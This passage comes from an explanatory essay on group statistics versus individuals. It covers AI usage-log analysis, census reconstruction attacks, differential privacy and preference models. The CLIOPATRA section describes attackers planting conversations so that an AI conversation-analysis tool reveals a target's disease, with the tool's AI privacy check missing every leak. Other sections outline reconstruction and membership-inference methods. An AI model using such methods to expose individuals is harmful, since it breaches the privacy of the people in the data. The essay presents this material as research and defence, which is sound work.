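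Kellen also objected that people make mistakes, so their choices don't always match their preferences. In a study by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, the smallest of ten majorities was 57%, so at most 57% of people could show all ten effects if nobody made mistakes. If everyone picks the wrong option 30% of the time, a true share p would produce an observed share of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), and an observed 57% implies a true 68%. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Reply to Commentaries*, accept the arithmetic but point out that an error rate of 70% would bring the share down to about a third. This is a weak answer, since someone who errs 70% of the time mostly picks what they don't want. Still, Kellen's correction only raises the maximum share, and provides no evidence that the effects occur together in the same people.

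Another commentator, Benjamin Scheibehenne, defended treating differences between people as noise because, he said, medians give more reliable predictions. Regenwetter and colleagues replied that the average roll of a die is 3.5, which no die ever shows. The example is fair, but it assumes that the analyst knows the die's six faces. An analyst with a few noisy answers from each person can't easily tell a lasting difference from a random error, so the group's median may predict a person's next answer better than that person's own record does.

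Ido Erev and Paul Feigin report that, in prediction contests, estimating how a population varies and predicting individuals from that works better than fitting each person separately. Regenwetter and colleagues question how such predictions are scored. They imagine a driving aid with 100 features that would be right 99.99% of the time. It works perfectly on 98 of them, but on one of the others it sends 0.5% of drivers the wrong way up a motorway exit, and on the last it sends a different 0.5% onto the pavement.

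Studies that fit theories to individuals support the view that people differ in kind as well as degree. *To each their own theory* tested more than 20 theories on each of 300 people, and almost every theory fit some of them best. Prospect theory did well, though a model that mixes several theories did better. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, gave 177 undergraduates and 94 business students 100 choices each for real money. In some choices, participants were first given a sum of money, and the outcomes were described as losses from it. Most participants seem to have considered only their final payment, so that losing $35 out of $70 counted as receiving $35. Under prospect theory, they would react to the loss itself.

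Large replications don't resolve this criticism. A 2020 study repeated the 1979 experiments in many countries and found the same patterns in the aggregate data. Nilsson and Juslin, in *Replications will not help*, respond that individuals typically show not much more than half of the expected paradoxes.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

Even a finding that holds for everybody in a group at one moment may not describe how any of them changes. In one example, fast typists made fewer errors than slow ones, but typists made more errors when they sped up. Similarly, if a survey finds that anxious people sleep worse, a therapist can't conclude from it that a patient will sleep better in a calmer week.

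In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar set out when patterns found across a group can be applied to the individuals in it. The process has to be *ergodic*, which requires that every person follows the same statistical model and that the model is stable over time. Few psychological processes meet both conditions, because people differ from one another and change as they learn, age and recover. If half of a group always rates its mood at 3 out of 10 and the other half at 7, a survey will show wide variation in mood although nobody's mood ever changes.

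In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018), Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus compared variation across people with variation across time in six studies that had assessed the same people many times. The averages agreed fairly well, but the spread around them was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups. A researcher who applies a group statistic to one person will therefore tend to be too confident in it.

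Some fields have begun to study people individually for this reason. The effect of social media on well-being seems to vary from person to person, and *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?* recommends that researchers either look for the factors that explain the variation or commit to studying one person at a time.

### Simulated respondents

Companies and social scientists have started giving surveys to language models instead of people. A *digital twin* is a model that is shown one person's answers to earlier questions and asked to answer new ones as that person would. Because the real person can answer the new questions too, researchers can use twins to test directly whether a model that reproduces a group's answers also reproduces each member's.

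Language models can predict group results well. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, and the predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones. Predictions for individuals are much weaker. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a mega-study of 19 experiments with a panel of Americans and their digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as each person would. Across people, the correlation between the twin's answer and the real person's answer averaged about 0.2.

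The two correlations don't measure quite the same thing, since one compares experiments and the other people. But the mega-study also found that the twins were 75% accurate, no better than simulated people given only demographic details such as age and sex. A high score of this kind is easy to get. If 100 people rate something from 1 to 5, with 10 choosing 1, 20 choosing 2, 40 choosing 3, 20 choosing 4 and 10 choosing 5, a program that answers 3 for everybody is off by 0.8 on average. That is a fifth of the scale's four-point range, so the program could score 80% accuracy without any information about individuals.

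Personal detail improved the correlation, so the twins captured some of what sets people apart. But they differed from one another less than the real people did, and they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. An error shared by a whole group doesn't cancel out in its average, so even the averages may be less reliable for poorer or more radical groups.

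Simulations may be more accurate when they use richer information about each person. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulated versions of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews and gave them questions from a long-running US social survey. The simulations matched 69% of the real answers. When the people answered again two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations given only demographic details reached 71% on the same measure, so those details accounted for most of the score. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

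### When the average is enough

An average is enough for a decision that depends only on a total. The average US household has 2.63 people, according to the census. No household has 2.63 people, but a town that expects 1,000 typical new households can plan for about 2,630 residents. A developer choosing how many bedrooms to build, however, needs to know how many households there are of each size.

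Even a question about the group as a whole can require more than the average. In the learning example, suppose the pass mark is 70% and a trainer wants to know how many of the ten people would pass after three sessions, when the average is 62%. If everyone improved gradually, nobody would pass, but if people improved in jumps, seven would.

An average describes individuals when they all want the same thing and only make occasional mistakes. If everybody prefers design A but picks the wrong one 30% of the time, 70% of choices will go to A, and the majority's choice will be everybody's preference. But the same 70% could also come from people with fixed tastes, if 70% of them always choose A and the rest always choose B. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two cases, because about 42% of people would change their answer if they were making mistakes and nobody would if their tastes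 were fixed.

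## What do AI usage logs say about the people using AI?

A *usage log*, the stored record of what people do with a product, contains many actions by the same users, so it could show on a large scale whether they have lasting tastes or are just making mistakes. But the statistics AI companies publish from their logs mostly describe conversations or messages, so readers have to work out what the figures mean for people.

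### How a conversation becomes a percentage

Anthropic first named its tool for this Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about every conversation in a sample, such as what task the user wants done. Ordinary software handles the simplest questions, such as how many messages the conversation contains.
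2. For open-ended questions, software turns each short answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together. Multiple-choice answers need only a tally.
3. Claude reads examples from each group and writes a title and a description, leaving out private details.
4. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.

Dropping small groups protects privacy, but it also removes rare uses, including ones that a few people may depend on every day.

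Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented conversations, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a manual check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. Anthropic warns that these figures cover only questions about a conversation's topic, and that the original paper didn't validate questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions. The tool puts each conversation in a single group, although about 10% span several topics. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

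*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, used a model to sort about 1.1 million messages into fixed categories, with one message taken from each sampled conversation. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a request for "10 more" is unclear on its own. The study left out business and education accounts, people who weren't logged in, and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training.

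### Conversations and the people who have them

Suppose 100 people use an assistant in one week.

| | People | Conversations per person | Of which about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 10 | 54 | 54 |
| People who sometimes code | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 60 | 4 | 0 |

Code accounts for 570 of the 900 conversations, or 63%. But only 40% of the people asked about code, and it made up 17.5% of the average person's conversations. Someone who read that 63% of use was coding could easily assume that most users are programmers.

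The share of conversations exceeds the average person's share by

Cov(n, s) / mean(n)

where n is the number of conversations a person has and s is the share of them about code. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with a higher n tend to have a higher s. The two shares are therefore equal only if how much people use the assistant is uncorrelated with how much of that use is coding.

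If the ten programmers moved half their work to another tool, the share of conversations about code would fall from 63% to 48%, though nobody would be coding less. A similar shift may explain why technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have increasingly used OpenAI's models through other tools.

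Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples of messages from a group of about 130,000 people. One had 1.58 million messages and counted each person in proportion to how much they wrote. The other limited the influence of heavy users by including at most six messages per person. Most of the study's figures weight people by how much they write, so although people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages from users who gave their age, they may not have made up 46% of those users.

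Anthropic's index of Claude use by country doesn't separate how many people use Claude from how much each of them uses it. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In the January 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) gives Denmark a score of 2.1. Danes may be about twice as likely as other people to use Claude, or equally likely but about twice as active.

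Surveys count people rather than messages. *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports a March 2026 survey by the research institute Epoch AI, in which half of employed Americans who had used AI in the past week said they used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. In June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. The findings are compatible because the survey figure covers only people with jobs, while the messages came from consumer accounts around the world and excluded accounts that companies buy for their staff.

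### From a task to somebody's job

The Economic Index matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, and then to the occupations that usually include those tasks. A conversation about fixing software counts as computing work even if a teacher started it.

The June 2026 edition allows a check on this because its survey asked people their occupation. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management accounted for only 4% of sessions. If respondents were typical of users, and managers had as many sessions as everyone else, at most 17% of managers' sessions could have been about management. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other tasks, and many respondents named judgment and management as things AI can't do. Managers may also be more willing than other users to answer surveys. Either way, the 4% doesn't show how many managers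 use Claude.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) criticise such figures more broadly in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed US workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. They compared the answers with published figures for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4.

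The largest mismatches were in generic tasks. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A lawyer revising a contract is editing, but under O*NET this would be part of drafting legal documents. Software that has the text of a conversation but not the user's occupation can't distinguish the two. As a result, the ten most common tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the companies' data, compared with 22% in the survey.

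Part of this gap probably comes from the survey, because a worker who can choose from only ten tasks can't report using AI for anything else. But the companies' figures also disagree with each other, which the survey's limits can't explain. Bick and colleagues found that no task had an adoption rate above 70%, so people who do very similar work differ in whether they use AI for it. Conversation data can't show this because it doesn't cover people who don't use the product.

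Economists use these indexes to study whether employment is falling in the occupations most exposed to AI. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that the scores mix up how useful AI is in an occupation with how many of the platform's conversations come from it. Their model is

measured exposure = ψ × true exposure + error

where ψ is the occupation's share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of employment. Computing occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 3.4% of US employment, so their ψ is about 9. For food preparation it is about 0.08. Adding more conversations makes the measured score more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true one, because the same people are still missing.

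To test this, Yin and Ogut ran the same analysis of US employment data from 2015 to 2024 with ten different exposure scores. The estimated fall in employment in more exposed occupations was nearly twice as large with some scores as with others. When they replaced Claude's consumer conversations with those from its business customers, the estimate changed from a fall to a rise that was not statistically significant. Reweighting the scores to match the workforce reduced an estimate based on Claude by 93% and one based on Copilot by 42%. The most exposed occupations had included statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries, but after the reweighting they were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

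Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as bounds on the true effect. Like contextual reinforcement, this requires an assumption about direction, namely that the tasks users bring from a given occupation are unrepresentative in the same direction as the mix of occupations. The reweighting also leaves part of the problem it is meant to solve, because it treats conversations matched to an occupation as coming from people in that occupation. The figures for managers suggest that this can be far from true.

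According to Anthropic's January 2026 edition, the share of workers in computing occupations accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use per head between US states. Like Robinson's, this is a correlation between areas, so it doesn't prove that computing workers are the ones using Claude. The survey is better evidence of that, since many of its respondents had computing jobs.

### Questions that always get an answer

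Anthropic warns in its August 2026 guidance that if a researcher's question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even when the conversation provides no basis for it. For example, if asked about each user's attitude to running, Claude might record that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes it, on the grounds that they seem to prefer sitting still.

The same mistake is more serious when the question is about harm. Suppose Claude makes an error in 30 of 1,000 conversations, and a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each one. The tool would return a fault for all 1,000, and the resulting groups would make errors look almost universal. Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer that there was nothing notable. It also warns that Claude tends to describe problems in strong terms, so a group of conversations in which Claude agreed with users might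 be labelled "uncritical sycophancy".

The three outside research groups that used the tool studied conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic summarises their early findings:

- Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted.
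- Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed.
- METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would have taken without AI with how long they actually took. Newer models seemed to save more time.

The Stanford figures are shares of conversations, so they don't show that most users delegate consequential work. The Oxford result doesn't show whether warmth cheers people up or cheerful people get warmer replies. It also relies on a kind of emotional judgement that the original tests of the tool didn't cover. METR did check Claude's time estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated, but users of newer models may differ from users of older ones.

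The results also depend on how researchers word their questions. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused misleading descriptions. Errors like this are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

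OpenAI used software to label each message as likely or unlikely to be part of someone's work. The software's instructions give a request to rewrite an HR complaint as an example of work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. But a beauty journalist might ask about ice for an article. Chatterji and colleagues got similar overall results when they allowed the label "uncertain", and the labels generally agreed with those of human judges. However, the judges also had only the text, and the researchers acknowledge that they never observed users' intentions directly.

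Putting each person in a single category can mislead, even when people state their wishes themselves. In its study of 80,508 Claude users, Anthropic assigned each person one main hope for AI. For 11%, that was more free time, but half of all respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit in their interview. The wording of a category matters too. When Anthropic classified people's worries, 27% were concerned about unreliability. When it classified the same interviews for signs that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, the figure was 37%.

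### Trends and changed habits

Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Work messages also more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold.

The share of non-work messages could have risen because new users were less interested in using AI for work or because existing users changed their habits. To separate these explanations, Chatterji and colleagues grouped users into cohorts by when they signed up. Newer cohorts sent a larger share of non-work messages, but the share also rose within each cohort. Among people who had joined by mid-2024, it rose almost exactly as it did among all users. They conclude that changes within cohorts were the main cause.

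Trends within cohorts are much better evidence than the overall trend, but a cohort's make-up can still change. Suppose 50 people in a cohort each send ten work messages a day and another 50 each send ten personal ones. If 25 of the work users switch to employer-provided accounts, which the study excludes, the non-work share of the cohort's messages rises from 50% to 67%, even though nobody's habits have changed. The study also found that messages per active user rose within every cohort, and attributed this to better models and to people discovering new uses. But the figure would also rise if light users stopped using ChatGPT.

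Comparing new and long-standing users at one moment can be even more misleading. Carrigan (2026), in *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations with it*, quotes an Anthropic finding that people who have used Claude for at least six months have 10% fewer personal conversations. Carrigan sees this as a challenge to his argument that people who start by giving a chatbot tasks will gradually confide in it. But the finding compares different people, and Anthropic says that Claude's early adopters were highly technical. In OpenAI's data, the longest-standing users also had the lowest share of non-work messages. But as with the typists, the trend over time was the opposite, and that share rose in every cohort.

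The personal share of Claude conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends, which could happen without any increase in the number of personal conversations. Suppose there are 35 personal and 65 work conversations on a Friday. If work conversations fell to 36 on Saturday and personal ones stayed at 35, the personal share would be 49%. Even if the number of personal conversations did rise, the same people might be switching from spreadsheets to recipes, or office workers might be logging off while other people log on.

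Some apparent trends in usage logs soon reverse. In January 2025, people handed whole tasks to Claude in 41% of conversations on its consumer app and worked through them with Claude in 56%. Anthropic calls these *automation* and *augmentation*. By August, automation had risen to 49% and overtaken augmentation, which Anthropic thought might reflect better models and users' growing familiarity with them. Three months later, automation had fallen to 45% and augmentation had risen to 52%. Anthropic then suggested that new features, such as memory, might have encouraged people to collaborate more. Both explanations assume that users changed their habits, but a change in who was using the app could have produced the same figures.

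### What people report about their own use

When Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, while 47% of Claude conversations at the time were classified that way. Among other explanations, Anthropic suggested that people may misdescribe their habits, use other companies' products for some tasks, or revise Claude's answers after the chat ends. The professionals may also have differed from typical Claude users, because Anthropic recruited them through websites that pay people for small tasks.

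But the two percentages could differ even if everyone reported accurately, because one is a share of people and the other is a share of conversations. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the 65% who mainly collaborate do so in 60% of theirs, and the other 35% collaborate in 23% of theirs, then 47% of all conversations are augmentation.

Message counts can also make it look as if hardly anyone turns to AI for emotional support. In the study of 80,508 users, 13% said that AI had given them emotional support or that they had seen it do so for others. Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. These figures come from different products, but they could be consistent if 13% of people spent about one message in seven on these topics and the rest sent none.

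The interviews have their own bias because people chose whether to take part. Anthropic invited everybody with a Claude account, and those who accepted were active users who had already found Claude worth using. Of those interviewed, 81% said that AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it. The figure doesn't cover people who tried Claude and gave up.

The linked survey of about 9,700 people is the strongest of these sources because it shows differences that pooled sessions would hide. The share of sessions in which women handed over whole tasks was about 7 percentage points lower than the share for men in similar occupations, and women spent more active time in chat. But women made up only 12% of the linked sample, so a total for all respondents would mostly describe men. Anthropic invited a random sample of users, but people chose whether to respond.

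Even linked records can't show whether people's skills are eroding as they use AI. People who delegated more to Claude were more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, and about as likely as others to say that they were learning more. But Anthropic points out that skills can erode even while people feel they are learning. To find out whether that is happening, researchers would have to test the same people's skills more than once.

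## Can published totals expose a particular person?

A few published totals reveal little about any one person, because many different sets of records could have produced them. But each extra total rules out some of those sets, and enough accurate totals may leave only one possible set.

### From totals to records

Suppose three people live on a block. A statistics office records each person's sex, whether they are 40 or over, and whether they receive a disability benefit. That makes eight kinds of person and 120 possible combinations of three residents. The office publishes only totals for the block.

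| Published total | Combinations still possible |
|---|---|
| Three people live here | 120 |
| One is a man | 40 |
| One is 40 or over | 14 |
| One receives the benefit | 5 |
| No man is 40 or over | 3 |
| Nobody under 40 receives the benefit | 1 |

The residents must be a man and a woman under 40 without the benefit, and a woman of 40 or over who receives it. None of the totals combines all three traits, yet a neighbour who knows the older woman can work out that she receives the benefit, because the totals leave only one possible answer for her.

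Small errors in published totals don't necessarily stop them from exposing a particular person. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database with one secret yes-or-no answer for each of n people, and an attacker who can ask how many people in any chosen subset answered yes. They proved that if every reply is off by much less than the square root of n, the attacker can recover nearly everybody's answer after enough questions. For 10,000 people, the errors would have to be around 100 to prevent this. An error of 100 is only 2% of a count of 5,000, but more than three times a count of 30.

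### Attacks on real totals

Studies of inherited disease compare the DNA of patients with that of other people at hundreds of thousands of markers. Researchers assumed that they could publish how common each variant was among the patients without identifying any of them. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was wrong. Their method needs one person's DNA profile and the variant frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. At each marker it calculates

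D = |person − reference| − |person − group|

The person's value is 0, 0.5 or 1 for zero, one or two copies of the variant. If the variant's frequency is 30% both in the reference population and among 999 members of the group, adding one member with two copies raises the group's frequency to 30.07%, so D is 0.0007 for that person. Chance differences between the group and the reference population are much larger than this at any one marker, but they tend to cancel out over 500,000 markers, while the person's small effect adds up.

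Homer and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of DNA from two to more than 200 people. They could detect a person whose DNA made up less than 0.1% of a mixture. Working out that someone's record is in a dataset is called *membership inference*. If everyone in the group has the same disease, it reveals that person's diagnosis. The attacker must already have the person's DNA profile, which rules out most strangers.

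The 2010 US census allowed a more thorough attack. The Census Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They used a method called *reconstruction*, in which software searches for records that match every table, much as in the three-person example. For one Alabama block with 16 residents, only one set of records fitted. When ages were grouped into 38 bands, 70% of inhabited blocks also had only one solution. These blocks were home to 97 million people, a number that would have fallen to 83 million without two of the tables. An attacker can check that a solution is unique without seeing any confidential data.

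A reconstructed record has no name on it, so an attacker has to match it to a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates to identify anyone. For this reason, *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out that reconstruction isn't a disclosure in itself. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so matching names to one of them proves little. That is a good objection where several reconstructions fit, but it doesn't apply to the 97 million people for whom there is only one.

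Other critics replied that guessing works just as well, and overall it does. With commercial lists of names, the attack gave the right race and ethnicity for 41% of the people it matched. Assigning everyone the most common combination on their block would have been right for 46%.

The attack did far better than guessing on people who differed from their neighbours. In the blocks with only one solution, 3.4 million people were each the only one of their sex and age band on the block and also differed from its most common race and ethnicity. Using accurate names and ages from the census, Abowd and colleagues matched 2.4 million of them and got the race and ethnicity right for 95% of the matches. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's mix was right 20% of the time. Commercial lists produced only about 0.6 million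 matches, but 95% of those were also right.

Counts of phones can also reveal individual movements. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) describes how to reconstruct individual paths from the number of users at each phone mast at each moment, with no prior information about the users. The method works because people move in regular and distinctive ways. If a remote mast serves one phone at 2 a.m. and one at 2.30, for example, it is probably the same phone. In two real datasets with tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of users, the recovered paths were about 73% to 91% accurate. The paths are anonymous, but an attacker who knows where somebody lives and works might well recognise that person's path.

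### Exposing a person and learning about people

The 2020 census recorded 96.7% of the residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, as white alone, so anyone who guesses that a particular resident is white will probably be right. Abowd and colleagues don't count this as a breach of confidentiality, because the guess would be just as good if that resident had never answered the census. A breach means learning something about a person that an attacker could not have learned without that person's own answers in the data.

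Learning what people are typically like is therefore different from exposing one of them. Group figures give the best guesses about people who resemble the group, while the census attack revealed the most about people who didn't. A company could learn that most of its users want short answers without exposing any of them. An intruder who identified one user's conversation would learn what that user had asked, but almost nothing about what other users want.

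### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* turns this comparison, with and without a person's data, into a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A method M of producing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less the published result can depend on any one person. Exact counts change whenever one person's answer does, so they can't meet this condition. The method therefore adds random noise.

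Suppose an office publishes a noisy count of the people in an area who receive a benefit, with ε set at 0.7. Since e^0.7 is about 2, any result is at most about twice as likely if a given person receives the benefit as if they don't. An intruder who thought there was a 50% chance that a neighbour receives it could become at most 67% sure, even knowing everyone else's answer. The standard way of adding noise gives a typical error of about 2 whatever the size of the count, which is trivial for a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 3 nearly useless.

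The privacy losses also add up. If the office published two such counts that included the neighbour, the combined ε would be 1.4 and the intruder could become 80% sure. An office that publishes billions of totals has to divide a fixed allowance of ε among them, so it must add more noise to each.

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the detailed tables of the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy for people unlike their neighbours fell from 95% to 22%, about the same as proportional guessing. An older protection, swapping households between places, left it at 76% or more even when half of all households were swapped. But the noise added by differential privacy affected small places most. The share of protected records that still matched a real one was 77% in blocks with at least 1,000 residents and 8% in blocks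 with fewer than ten.

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise from its new statistical products. In *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), it told the bureau to publish less detailed figures instead and to withhold figures only as a last resort. A department spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, expects most mapmakers to find the less detailed redistricting data unusable. Another expert warns that counties with a couple of hundred people might get no figures at all.

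The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) supports the order but acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the detail published about small areas and groups. Much of the harm therefore falls on small groups either way, because noise makes their figures unreliable and the alternatives may remove them.

### Totals from AI conversations

AI companies publish far fewer totals than a census does, but people tell chatbots things that no census asks. When Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations through its analysis tool, it also published a *threat model*, which sets out the harms it wants to prevent and who might try to cause them. Anthropic lists four harms:

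- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about a small, identifiable group
- linking an organisation to an activity it hasn't made public.

The imagined intruder is a competent outsider who can use everything Anthropic publishes, any public source and the most capable AI models. Learning that some Claude users are job hunting doesn't count as a harm, because that is true of millions of people and identifies none of them.

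The tool hides categories with too few users, but readers can sometimes recover a hidden count by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to one of the four disclosures, which seems reasonable when the hidden category is a mood. Recovering the count would matter more if the category were a diagnosis and other tables broke down the same 100 conversations by region and age. An intruder can't easily combine tables from different studies, because their samples differ, but a single study can produce several tables from the same sample.

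Anthropic gave a privacy lab at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, with more on offer, to attack data it was about to publish. The lab did not reidentify any users. It linked one group of conversations to a popular open source project with high confidence, because the group's description contained phrases unique to the tool. This exposed nobody, since many unrelated people use the project, but Anthropic plans to require substantially more users in each group.

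A failed attack doesn't prove that a system is safe. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of the tool, using invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 public ones. In their attack, an intruder who knows a few facts about the target adds conversations designed to make the tool reveal more. Tamkin and colleagues had found no private data in the tool's output when they audited 5,000 conversations, but they had not considered this kind of intruder.

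When the tool ran on Claude models, an intruder who knew only the target's age, sex and one symptom used its output to identify the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% from those facts alone. A more cautious intruder, who guessed only when the output revealed the disease, made a guess in 17% of cases and was always right. Across four families of models, the intruder extracted a disease from 163 descriptions, and an AI check meant to catch private details flagged none of them.

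Larger samples were safer. When the intruder knew five symptoms, the cautious version found the disease in 26% of cases with 1,000 conversations and 2% with 100,000, though every answer it gave was still correct. The outside studies used even larger samples, drawn at random from far more conversations, and Anthropic announces the sampling dates only afterwards. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance, and that the audit did not test for this. Their experiment shows that the protection depends on the attack being impractical, but not that Anthropic's published data exposes anyone.

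The privacy blogger Ted suggested in *Research highlight* that the tool might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason weakened in August 2026, when Anthropic released the output of the three outside studies.

Google has built a differentially private alternative, described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), that groups similar conversations and summarises them from keywords chosen with noisy counts. Google has since used it to study requests for AI-generated images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of it running on Claude models, with ε set at 25, the cautious intruder's answers were right only 48% of the time.

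But e^25 is about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee at ε = 25 is almost meaningless, even though the noise made this attack less reliable. A smaller ε would give a stronger guarantee but require more noise, and the system already misses some topics. The guarantee also covers only a single conversation, so a person who mentions the same illness in fifty conversations has much weaker protection than someone who mentions it once.

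## What do user ratings reveal about what people want from AI?

Usage logs record what people did with an AI system, and user feedback is supposed to record what they thought of it. Companies also train models on this feedback, so ratings that misrepresent a product's users can make its answers worse for everyone.

### Who leaves a rating

Most people never rate an answer. Suppose users rate 40 of 1,000 conversations, 20 with a thumbs up and 20 with a thumbs down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating, 500 conversations went well. But if dissatisfied users rate 10% of their conversations and satisfied users rate 2.5% of theirs, the same 40 ratings mean that 800 went well.

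*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where only 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of its answers were good. If both figures are right, people who got a bad answer were more than nine times as likely to rate it as people who got a good one.

The researchers simulated the problem using a public dataset of answers scored by the language model GPT-4. Simulated users then rated some of these answers, with dissatisfied users up to 30 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The raw share of positive ratings differed from the true share of good answers by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction that weights each topic by how often it comes up, and adjusts for how likely people are to rate, had an error of 4 to 13 points. It worked only when the researchers supplied rough prior knowledge of the response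 rates. Similar methods without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points.

Morandi and Viswanathan think companies can learn from their own feedback how readily dissatisfied users leave ratings. That seems too optimistic, because the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up also depends on how many users are dissatisfied, which is what the company is trying to find out. It would learn more by asking a random sample of users for a rating, provided most of them answered.

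Comments people type during a conversation are skewed too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that users often complained in later messages but rarely praised an answer. Someone who gets a good answer usually has no reason to say so. Prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, so a company that treated praise as a mark of quality would give toxic requests extra weight.

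### From many comparisons to one score

Companies also ask users or paid raters to choose between two answers. They use these comparisons to train a *preference model*, which gives every answer a score, u. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula:

P(A chosen over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

If answers A and B have the same score, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. It predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time if A's score is 1 higher than B's, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The company can then train its AI system to produce answers that score highly.

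The formula has no term for the person making the choice, so the model treats everyone's choices as if one person had made them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as a rater's income, their mood or the instructions they received. They prove that the model then ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the alternatives.

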